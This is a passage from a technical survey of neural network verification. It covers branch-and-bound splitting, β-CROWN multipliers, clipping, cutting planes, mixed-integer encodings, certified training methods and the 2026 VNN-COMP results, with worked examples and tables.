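Skipping some bound computations saves time on true properties. The tool in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies several splits at once and backtracks if it has split too far, which reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent. This approach relies on the bound rising with nearly every split. Ren and colleagues checked this on the α,β-CROWN verifier, which optimises its slopes afresh in each case, so a split can make the bound worse. That happened in only 0.1 to 3.4 per cent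 of splits on the five networks tested. A proof with n closed cases contains n − 1 splits and therefore 2n − 1 bound computations. If the order of splits stays the same, skipping can save at most the n − 1 computations that closed no case, or about half.

### Passing a split into the bounds

A split fixes the state of one ReLU, which then needs no relaxation. The constraint that defines the case, v ≥ 0 or v ≤ 0, is easy to lose, however, because linear bound propagation takes its final minimum over the whole input box. The network

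c(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, with x between −1 and 3,

from an earlier section always outputs 0. Suppose the specification is c(x) > −0.5. Without a split, the chord gives ReLU(−x) ≤ (3 − x)/4, and the best lower slope for the other ReLU leads to a bound of −0.75. Now split on the first ReLU. Where x ≥ 0, it returns x, and

c(x) ≥ x − (3 − x)/4 − x = x/4 − 3/4.

Over the whole box, this line is lowest at x = −1, where it equals −1. That point lies outside the case, and the bound is worse than before the split.

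β-CROWN repairs this by subtracting βx from the line, for some β ≥ 0. Where x ≥ 0, the subtraction can only lower the line, so the result is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1/4, the line is flat at −0.75. In the other case, where x ≤ 0, the method adds βx instead, and the best bound is again −0.75. Both cases are still open because the second ReLU still has its chord. Splitting on that ReLU too gives four cases:

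| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | c(x) | Minimum over the box | Bound with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | active | x | −1 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | −x | −3 | 0 |

The last two cases contain only the point x = 0. No ReLU is left to split, so a verifier that ignored the constraints could not prove the property, even though it is true. *Beta-CROWN* explains that, for this reason, CROWN with branch and bound is complete only if a slow linear programming solver checks for impossible cases, whereas β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete without one. If no input satisfies a case's constraints, the bound can grow without limit as the multipliers grow, and the verifier can detect this and close the case.

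In a larger network, each split ReLU has its own multiplier, which enters when back-substitution reaches its layer. The verifier improves the multipliers by gradient steps together with the slopes, as in α-CROWN, and every non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound. With the best slopes and multipliers, and with fixed bounds l and u on the hidden neurons, the result equals that of the triangle linear program with the split constraints added. (The paper motivates the method with the bound −2 ≤ x + y ≤ 2 under the constraint x − y ≥ 0. In that example the constraint changes nothing, because x = y = 1 and x = y = −1 both satisfy it.)

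### Tightening the hidden bounds in each case

The first split in the example didn't settle the second ReLU, even though x ≥ 0 implies −x ≤ 0, because the verifier still used the old bounds of [−3, 1] on that ReLU's input. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing implementations compute the bounds once at the start because recomputing them for every hidden neuron in every case takes too long. The paper's method updates the old bounds in two faster ways.

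Relaxed clipping uses a linear constraint to shrink the input box. It computes how far each input can go when all the others take their most favourable values. In the example, x ≥ 0 shrinks the box to [0, 3]. The input of the second ReLU then lies in [−3, 0], so the unit is stable and c(x) is exactly 0. The proof needs two cases instead of four. The verifier stores each neuron's linear bounds, so it only has to evaluate them on the smaller box instead of propagating again. Zhou and colleagues mention a network where this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for new propagation.

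A box can't represent a constraint such as x₁ ≥ x₂ on the unit square, so relaxed clipping gains nothing there. Complete clipping applies the constraint to one hidden neuron at a time. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ − 2x₂ has a minimum of −2 on the square, but −1 where x₁ ≥ x₂. To find this tighter bound, the method adds β(x₂ − x₁), which is never positive where x₁ ≥ x₂ and β ≥ 0, and looks for the β that gives the sum the highest minimum over the square. With β = 1 the sum is −x₂, and the bound is −1. The bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β whose slope changes only where some input's coefficient becomes zero, so the method can find the maximum by sorting those points. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier after another. This took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with similar errors.

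When the verifier splits inputs instead of ReLUs, it can use the output bound as a constraint to shrink the input region. For the max network on the unit square with the specification y ≤ 1.2, the linear bound y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 proves the specification wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4. The remaining points all have both inputs at 0.4 or above. On that smaller square, the bound tightens to (x₁ + x₂ + 0.6)/2, and the only points left unproved have both inputs at 0.8 or above. There the bound is at most 1.1, which completes the proof after three bound computations and no splits. Repeated quartering needed seven boxes. Clip-and-Verify combines splitting with this shrinking step, called clipping, which it applies to each half after a split.

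The table gives the number of cases and the total time for three benchmarks with input splitting. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers. Relaxed clipping here includes clipping after the split.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
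| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The number of cases is a poor measure of progress by itself. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the cases, but the verifier proved the same 40 properties with complete clipping, relaxed clipping or no clipping. All three versions proved 194 properties on NN4Sys, and on ACAS Xu clipping raised the count from 138 to 139. The times without clipping seem to come from a competition report and may have been measured on a different machine, so it is safer to compare the two kinds of clipping with each other. On lsnc, complete clipping needed about a twelfth as many cases as relaxed clipping, but each case took about 11 times as long. On NN4Sys, it needed 7 per cent fewer cases, but each took 2.6 times as long.

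Clipping made a larger difference on harder problems. On a stability problem for a quadrotor drone model, the search without clipping did not finish in three days. With relaxed clipping it took 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, and with complete clipping it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. On a version with a larger region, only the search with complete clipping finished.

### Constraints that hold in every case

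Cutting planes let one case profit from work on another. Give each unstable ReLU a variable aᵢ that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. Suppose the verifier has closed a case, and the proof used only two of its constraints, that ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 2 is inactive. Then no counterexample anywhere has this combination, and the verifier can add

a₁ ≤ a₂

to all open cases. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, gives the general rule: if a set of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, at least one of them must be different in any counterexample. Such a cut helps only if it leaves out some of the closed case's constraints. With all of them included, it excludes only the case that the verifier has just closed, and no other open case overlaps with that one.

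According to Zhou and colleagues, GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS adds cuts derived from conflicts. They ran β-CROWN and BICCOS on the same hardware, each with and without clipping. The table gives the number of properties proven.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
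| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

β-CROWN alone left 92 of the 426 possible proofs unfinished. With cuts and clipping together, BICCOS completed 32 of them. All four versions split on ReLUs, so the gain comes from using each split better.

### Units that remain curved

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, but units such as tanh and the sigmoid are curved almost everywhere. GenBaB, a method for general nonlinear units, splits a unit's input z at a chosen point s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. The ReLU split is the special case s = 0.

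Splitting an interval tightens the linear upper bound on a function such as z². On an interval of width w, the chord lies above z² by up to w²/4. For z between −1 and 1, the largest gap is 1. A split at 0 reduces it to 1/4 on each side, and every further halving divides it by four. The gap never reaches zero, so finitely many splits can't guarantee exact bounds, although the verifier can still prove a property that holds with some margin. *Beta-CROWN* accordingly notes that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such units.

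Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on a small vision transformer, which contains curved operations such as softmax. The share of properties proven rose from 59 to 61 per cent, and the average time per proof fell from 22 to 11 seconds. The other 39 per cent remain unproven, but no counterexamples to them are known.

### The same cases as binary variables

Instead of writing a search for neural networks, one can give the cases to a general mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises linear functions when some variables have to be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input v between l and u, the constraints are

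r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ v − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force r = 0 and v ≤ 0 when a = 0, and r = v and v ≥ 0 when a = 1. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, r is largest at a = (v − l)/(u − l), where it lies on the chord of the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from this relaxation and then splits on the binary variables, so it too performs a branch and bound search.

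The constants in the constraints affect how many cases the solver needs. Some versions replace both u and −l with the larger of the two, M. For l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxed constraints allow r ≤ (v + 3)/2, which at v = 0 is 1.5, twice the chord's 0.75. The encoding is still exact when the integer variables take whole values, but the search starts from a looser bound.

Some ReLUs don't need a binary variable. When the solver minimises the network's output and a ReLU in the last hidden layer has a positive output weight, minimisation pushes the ReLU's output r down to the larger of 0 and its input v. This is its true value, so the relaxation loses nothing at this unit. When the solver maximises the output, the same holds for units with negative weights. Computing both the minimum and the maximum therefore takes one binary variable per last-layer unit instead of two. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du,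 2026) develops this into an encoding and proves that, unless P = NP, no such reduction is possible in earlier layers. Its verifier treats each hidden layer in turn as the last one. The new encoding by itself reduced the time by up to 34 per cent compared with the standard encoding.

### Bounds alone and bounds with splitting

*Beta-CROWN* compared three kinds of method on the same images, networks and values of ε. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. PRIMA uses multi-neuron relaxations without splitting. The upper limit comes from attacks.

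| Network | Linear bounds | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

On the first network, β-CROWN took 7 seconds per image and PRIMA took 42. In the last row, the bounds alone were nearly sufficient, and splitting added nothing.

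The difference between the linear bounds and β-CROWN overstates the effect of splitting, because β-CROWN also optimises its slopes, and the table has no column for optimised slopes without splits. A graphics processor can't explain the difference, though, because a method that computes one bound and stops gets the same bound on any machine.

A faster analysis lets case splitting prove more properties before time runs out. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with the same DeepPoly analysis in their tool Scepter and in an older library. Scepter proved 68 properties, each within 25 seconds, for which the older library ran out of time. The gain came from speed, since the cases and mathematical bounds were the same, but that speed would have proven nothing new without splitting.

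Changing only the time limit also isolates the effect of splitting, because more time allows the verifier to examine more cases while the method stays the same. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran α,β-CROWN with three time limits. The table shows the percentage of images verified.

| Network | ReLUs | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
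| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 33 | 35 | 40 | 90 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 46 | 49 | 50 | 96 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 23 | 28 | 28 | 86 |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 91 |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 41 | 43 | 44 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 107,496 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

On the first six networks, 200 times as much time added between 2 and 8 percentage points. The number of cases a verifier can process grows in proportion to time, but each further level of splits doubles the number of open cases. If no case closes on the way, 200 times as many cases cover fewer than eight further levels, because 2⁸ is 256. The experiment shows that nearly all of the benefit on these networks comes early, but it doesn't show how much the first 10 seconds of splitting added over the bounds alone.

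### Which split to choose

With the same bounding method, the ReLU a verifier splits next can determine whether it finishes the proof. A common rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound, then splits the one with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes the bounds that would result from splitting each, and picks the one with the best bounds. Other verifiers train a graph neural network to choose the ReLU.

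*Beta-CROWN* tested the first two rules on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit and everything else fixed. On the Base network, FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000, the average time from 226 to 118 seconds, and the share of properties that timed out from 6 to 3 per cent. On the Deep network, it reduced the number of cases from 205 to 41 but saved less than half a second, because trying out candidates also takes time.

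Results were similar with Lagrangian decomposition, an older bounding method. With it, 20 per cent of the Base properties timed out under BaBSR, 16 per cent under a learned rule and 7 per cent under FSB. These figures come from different papers and perhaps different machines, but replacing BaBSR with FSB prevented at least half of the time-outs in both comparisons.

### Fewer cases or faster ones

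A tighter relaxation closes cases earlier but takes longer on each one. The results for the Base network cover a wide range of trade-offs between tightness and time per case. All four methods in the table use BaBSR to choose their splits. The averages include runs that timed out, so they don't measure the average size of a finished proof.

| Bounding method | Cases per second | Average cases | Timed out |
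|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle program, ordinary solver | 0.4 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, graphics processor | 242 | 195,480 | 20% |
| Active set, graphics processor | 31 | 12,005 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, graphics processor | 2,254 | 509,609 | 6% |

According to *Beta-CROWN*, Lagrangian decomposition is only as powerful as the triangle program. The drop from 36 to 20 per cent therefore comes mostly from faster computation. The active-set method uses a relaxation tighter than the triangle, of the kind that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues studied. It processes cases about 8 times more slowly than the decomposition, but its tighter bounds more than make up for this, and far fewer properties time out.

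β-CROWN went through 42 times as many cases as the active-set method and processed them 72 times as fast. It finished somewhat sooner on average, but the two methods solved almost the same number of properties, 94 and 93 out of 100. The authors' statement that the extra cost of the tighter relaxation usually offsets its benefit is about right for time. It is less clear for the number of proofs.

MN-BaB uses multi-neuron relaxations during the search. The theorem on partition complexity in the last section supports this approach, since P₁ never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation. But the theorem covers only the number of cases, not the time each one takes, and MN-BaB's relaxation is much weaker than P₁. On the oval22 benchmark, MN-BaB proved 19 properties in a 2022 competition, and β-CROWN proved 20 in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. MN-BaB averaged 137 seconds and β-CROWN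 29 seconds, on different machines. This comparison is too limited to settle whether multi-neuron relaxations help, but it shows no sign of the exponential advantage that is possible in theory.

So far, methods that tighten the bounds with little extra computation have done better. BICCOS and complete clipping both add constraints to fast linear bounds instead of replacing them with a slower relaxation. On CNN-A-Adv, the MNIST network in the earlier table, β-CROWN now certifies 71 per cent of the images and BICCOS 76, with an upper limit of 76.5. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, cuts and clipping together raise the share certified from 47 to 51.5 per cent. The upper limit there is 65, so 13.5 per cent of the images are still undecided.

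### Where splitting stops helping

For images, which have too many input dimensions to split, the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs are unstable and how loose their bounds are. The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of difficulty. In the table of time limits, half of all images remain undecided after 2,000 seconds for the network with 500 ReLUs, while none remain undecided for the ResNet with 107,496. The ResNet's developers trained it to be easy to verify, but it classifies only 29 per cent of the images correctly.

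Loose starting bounds are probably the main obstacle on the small MNIST networks. In its tests on such networks, *Beta-CROWN* spent up to 80 per cent of the time tightening some of the hidden bounds with a mixed-integer solver before the search began. It then certified 69.9 per cent on the 5×100 network, while α,β-CROWN without this preparation reached 40 per cent in Liao and colleagues' experiments. The test images and machines differed, but the gap is far larger than any gain from a longer search. Liao and colleagues point out that this preparation is slow and doesn't scale beyond about 2,000 ReLUs.

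One proposed verifier splits on only a few ReLUs at a time, but does so for every hidden neuron. It first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the rest, it computes bounds neuron by neuron, solving a small mixed-integer problem for each in which only the most important ReLUs have binary variables and the others keep their triangle relaxations. It merges the cases within each problem into one pair of bounds, so the number of cases doesn't multiply from layer to layer.

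To choose the important ReLUs, the method solves one linear program and computes a score for each unit from its values in the solution. The score never underestimates how much encoding the unit exactly would improve the bound, so a unit with a low score can safely keep its triangle relaxation. The method needs about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy.

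On the difficult networks, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58 per cent to 8–15 per cent, with average times of 46 to 417 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 2,000 seconds. On the 5×100 network, an exact encoding of every ReLU verified 40 per cent of the images with a limit of 10,000 seconds, which was no better than α,β-CROWN.

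## How much robustness has been verified

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two convolutional networks with the same seven-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The first used adversarial training, which means training on images altered by an attack. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, found no counterexample for 73.26 per cent of the test images, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2 per cent of the first 500. The second network used certified training. It withstood AutoAttack on 70.71 per cent of the test images, and the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the first 500.

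### Training a network to be verified

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If y is the true class and mⱼ = f_y(x) − f_j(x) is its margin over class j, the loss is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes j.

Larger margins give a smaller loss. Robust training aims to reduce the worst-case loss, the maximum of L over all inputs within ε of x. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it.

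Adversarial training evaluates L at an input that an attack has found, so the result is at or below the worst case. Interval training uses interval analysis to compute a lower bound on each margin over the whole box, then evaluates L at these bounds. Since L grows as the margins shrink, the result is at or above the worst case. A network with a low interval loss is easy to certify, but plain interval training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy.

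The more successful recent methods combine the two. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α)·L(attack) + α·L(interval), with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two classes, the attack has reduced the margin to 0.5, and the interval bound on the margin is −1. The corresponding losses are 0.47 and 1.31, and with α = 0.1 the mixed loss is 0.56. CC-IBP, a closely related method, mixes the margins before computing the loss, which gives a margin of 0.9·0.5 − 0.1·1 = 0.35 and a loss of 0.53.

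SABR reaches a similar compromise by shrinking the box. It runs an attack, places a small box of radius λε around the point it finds, shifts the small box if needed to keep it inside the full box, and computes the interval loss only on the small box. Setting λ = 1 gives interval training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the trained network on the full box.

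The weight of the interval term, α, can be very small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tests values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. As α decreased, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

Their own method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack term. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images that the teacher gives on clean ones. It still adds the interval loss. De Palma's CC-Dist also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but trains the second network to match the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer.

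### Why loose bounds train better networks

De Palma notes that among the relaxations people tried in training, the loosest gave the best results. This is surprising because tighter bounds are closer to the worst-case loss. Verifiers still do better with tighter relaxations once training is over.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, attribute this to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. A small example shows what goes wrong with continuity. Let

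r = ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1,

where training can change the bias b. For b between −1 and 1, the true minimum of r is 0, and interval analysis finds it. CROWN's area rule uses a lower line with slope 0 if b is negative and slope 1 otherwise. Just below b = 0 its lower bound is 0, but at b = 0 it drops to −1. From there it rises as b − 1.

Suppose training is at b = 0.1, where this bound is −0.9 with slope +1, and the bound needs to rise to 0. A gradient step increases b, and the bound only gets back to 0 at b = 1. Reducing b by slightly more than 0.1 would have been enough, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jump.

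Zonotopes avoid the jump because their lower bound in the example, (b² − 1)/2, is continuous, so discontinuity can't explain why they also train worse than intervals. Sensitivity helps explain the difference. If x also has a positive trainable weight w, the zonotope bound becomes (b² − w²)/(2w) while the ReLU is unstable, whereas the interval bound is max(0, b − w). In a deep network, the zonotope's ratios are used to compute further ratios, so a small change in an early weight can change the final bound in complicated ways. The interval bound is piecewise linear in each single weight. Jovanović and colleagues compared several relaxations and tried to repair their weaknesses, but improving one property often made another worse.

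A third explanation concerns the kind of network that interval training produces. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box around a network's outputs divided by the width of the box that interval analysis computes. Take

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true range of z is [−2, 2], because x₂ cancels, but intervals give [−4, 4], so the tightness is ½. If y₂ were x₁ + x₂ instead, nothing would cancel and the tightness would be 1. Interval training penalises the first kind of network and so pushes the weights towards the second kind.

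According to Melis and colleagues, training increases propagation tightness only when it uses intervals. Too much pressure towards tightness is harmful because it stops paths from cancelling, which gives the network less freedom to fit the data. This is consistent with the success of SABR and MTL-IBP, which apply less pressure. But propagation tightness mainly explains why interval training works. Continuity and sensitivity are still needed to explain why a network trained on tighter bounds doesn't become equally easy to verify with those bounds.

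Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested the optimisation explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They trained networks to minimise the average loss over small random changes to the weights. In the example, averaging over noise in b with a standard deviation of 0.2 turns the jump into a steep but continuous slope. At b = 0.1, the slope of the averaged bound is about −1.1 instead of +1, so a gradient step moves b back across the jump.

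They estimate this averaged slope in two ways. One compares loss values at many randomly changed weights, which takes a lot of computation. The other averages the gradients at those weights. It is much faster, but it would still miss the jump in the example above because none of the individual gradients contain it. With smoothing, tight relaxations beat the leading methods on the same architecture in many settings, which is good evidence that the difficulty lay in the optimisation rather than in tightness itself. However, the best certified accuracies for ReLU networks still come from losses with an interval term.

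### Certified accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues published the results, shown here as percentages. The last column is the percentage of images that were either certified or timed out.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Certified or timed out |
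|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

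Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on the share of images that a network classifies correctly and robustly, because some of the images on which the verifier timed out may be robust too. For the wide network at 2/255, the true share is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent, and for the narrower one it is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. The wide network may well be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

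More time would narrow these ranges, at a considerable price. The 2,994 timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computation.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly improved in eight years. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues reached 32.04 per cent in 2018 with plain interval training, about 3.5 points less than the better network in the table. Melis and colleagues collected the best published results for several methods, which suggest that little of this gain came from the new loss functions. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

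| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval training | 55.99 | 35.28 | 19.82 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 35.34 | 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 64.60 | 35.52 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |
| SortNet (no ReLUs) | 56.94 | 40.39 | 18.18 |

Plain interval training, with better tuning and initialisation than in 2018, now reaches 35.28 per cent at 8/255. The newer methods add at most about half a point to that, but they add about 9 points at 2/255 and about 8 points on TinyImageNet.

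Small differences in such tables mean little. De Palma trained networks with CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each and found 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±0.50 and ±0.39 points at 8/255. The ReLU networks in the table differ by at most 0.56 points at that ε. Results also depend on the set-up. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software, it reached 59.80 per cent at 2/255, while De Palma reports an average of 64.43.

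For ReLU networks, Kaulen reports the highest figures at 2/255 (66.04 per cent) and on TinyImageNet (28.35 per cent), both slightly above AD-CERT's. At 8/255, SortNet's 40.39 per cent is the highest for any network in either table. Figures on MNIST are much higher, with AD-CERT reaching 98.53 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 93.98 per cent at 0.3. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies only 14.12 per cent at 1/255, though its ordinary accuracy is only 28.62 per cent.

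### The 2026 competition

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same networks and specifications. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each with one network, one specification and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and added up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

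| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proven | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Without the penalties for wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have come third.

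α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It had won the four competitions before that as well.

Vibecheck is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months by "vibe coding", in which they described what they wanted and a language model wrote the program. They used Claude Code, mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. The tool combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer solving, with a branch and bound search that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". It solved 98 per cent as many instances as the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the regular track. The largest part of the gap came from a traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck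 found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

The result is striking for two months of work, but most of the methods were already published, and several earlier verifiers have open code. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers and proposed or co-proposed three of the regular benchmarks, while the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven. Teams naturally propose problems that their own tools can handle to some extent, so the rankings may slightly overstate how good both tools are.

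SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs one attack, then computes linear bounds with fixed and with optimised slopes, and never splits into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Part of the difference arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has no results for some benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that attacks find most known violations, while most proofs need more than one pass of bounds.

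The winner solved 94 per cent of all instances, which sounds like a nearly finished field. But 1,080 of the 3,373 instances come from safeNLP, whose two networks have about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN solved 13 of the 24 benchmarks completely. Of the 209 instances it left open, 190 are in five benchmarks of image classifiers:

- vision transformers: 77 of 200
- CIFAR-100: 40 of 200
- CORA's networks for digits and small colour images: 28 of 180
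- TinyImageNet: 23 of 200
- Kaulen's networks with certified training: 22 of 60

Kaulen chose his 60 instances to be difficult. For each network, he took seven that α,β-CROWN had settled within 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

### How large the networks are

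The largest network in the regular track is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for this network, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some specifications allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. The results show that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not what share of ordinary images it could certify at a useful ε, because there are only 18 specifications and some of them hold most of the image constant.

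The two vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with 86 million in ViT-Base, a common full-size model. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 specifications at ε = 1/255. The test set is harder than average because the designers removed images that simple linear bounds could certify.

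The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, more than α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's result lowered the other tools' scores, because the best tool on each benchmark sets the scale. If the organisers disregarded that result, α,β-CROWN would get 100 points on this benchmark instead of 61.5.

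Memory is another limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier computes anything. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts to verification two methods that were developed for training large models and that divide a network between graphics processors.

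In tensor parallelism, each processor holds part of the weights and does part of the calculation. With two processors, peak memory on a network with that layer fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But exact intermediate bounds would require extra communication between the processors, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use intervals for some of the hidden neurons, and the bounds get looser with depth. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the bounds matched the single-processor ones to within rounding for the shallowest network but differed by more than 700 for the deepest.

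The second method splits the weights only for storage. Each processor assembles a layer's full weights just before using them and discards them afterwards. The bounds remain bit-for-bit identical, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition. They also found that during branch and bound the optimised slopes take up more memory than the weights, and the method does not reduce the memory used by the slopes.

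### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Some networks need no bound propagation because their architecture limits how fast the outputs can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input. If every layer has this property, so does the whole network. Measure distance by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A change of length ε then moves the vector of scores by at most ε, and the difference between two scores by at most √2·ε. The prediction is therefore constant within distance ε whenever

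f_c(x) − f_j(x) > √2·ε for every other class j.

For ε = 36/255, a common choice, a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify a prediction. Checking the margin takes one run of the network, so a user can certify each new prediction as it is made.

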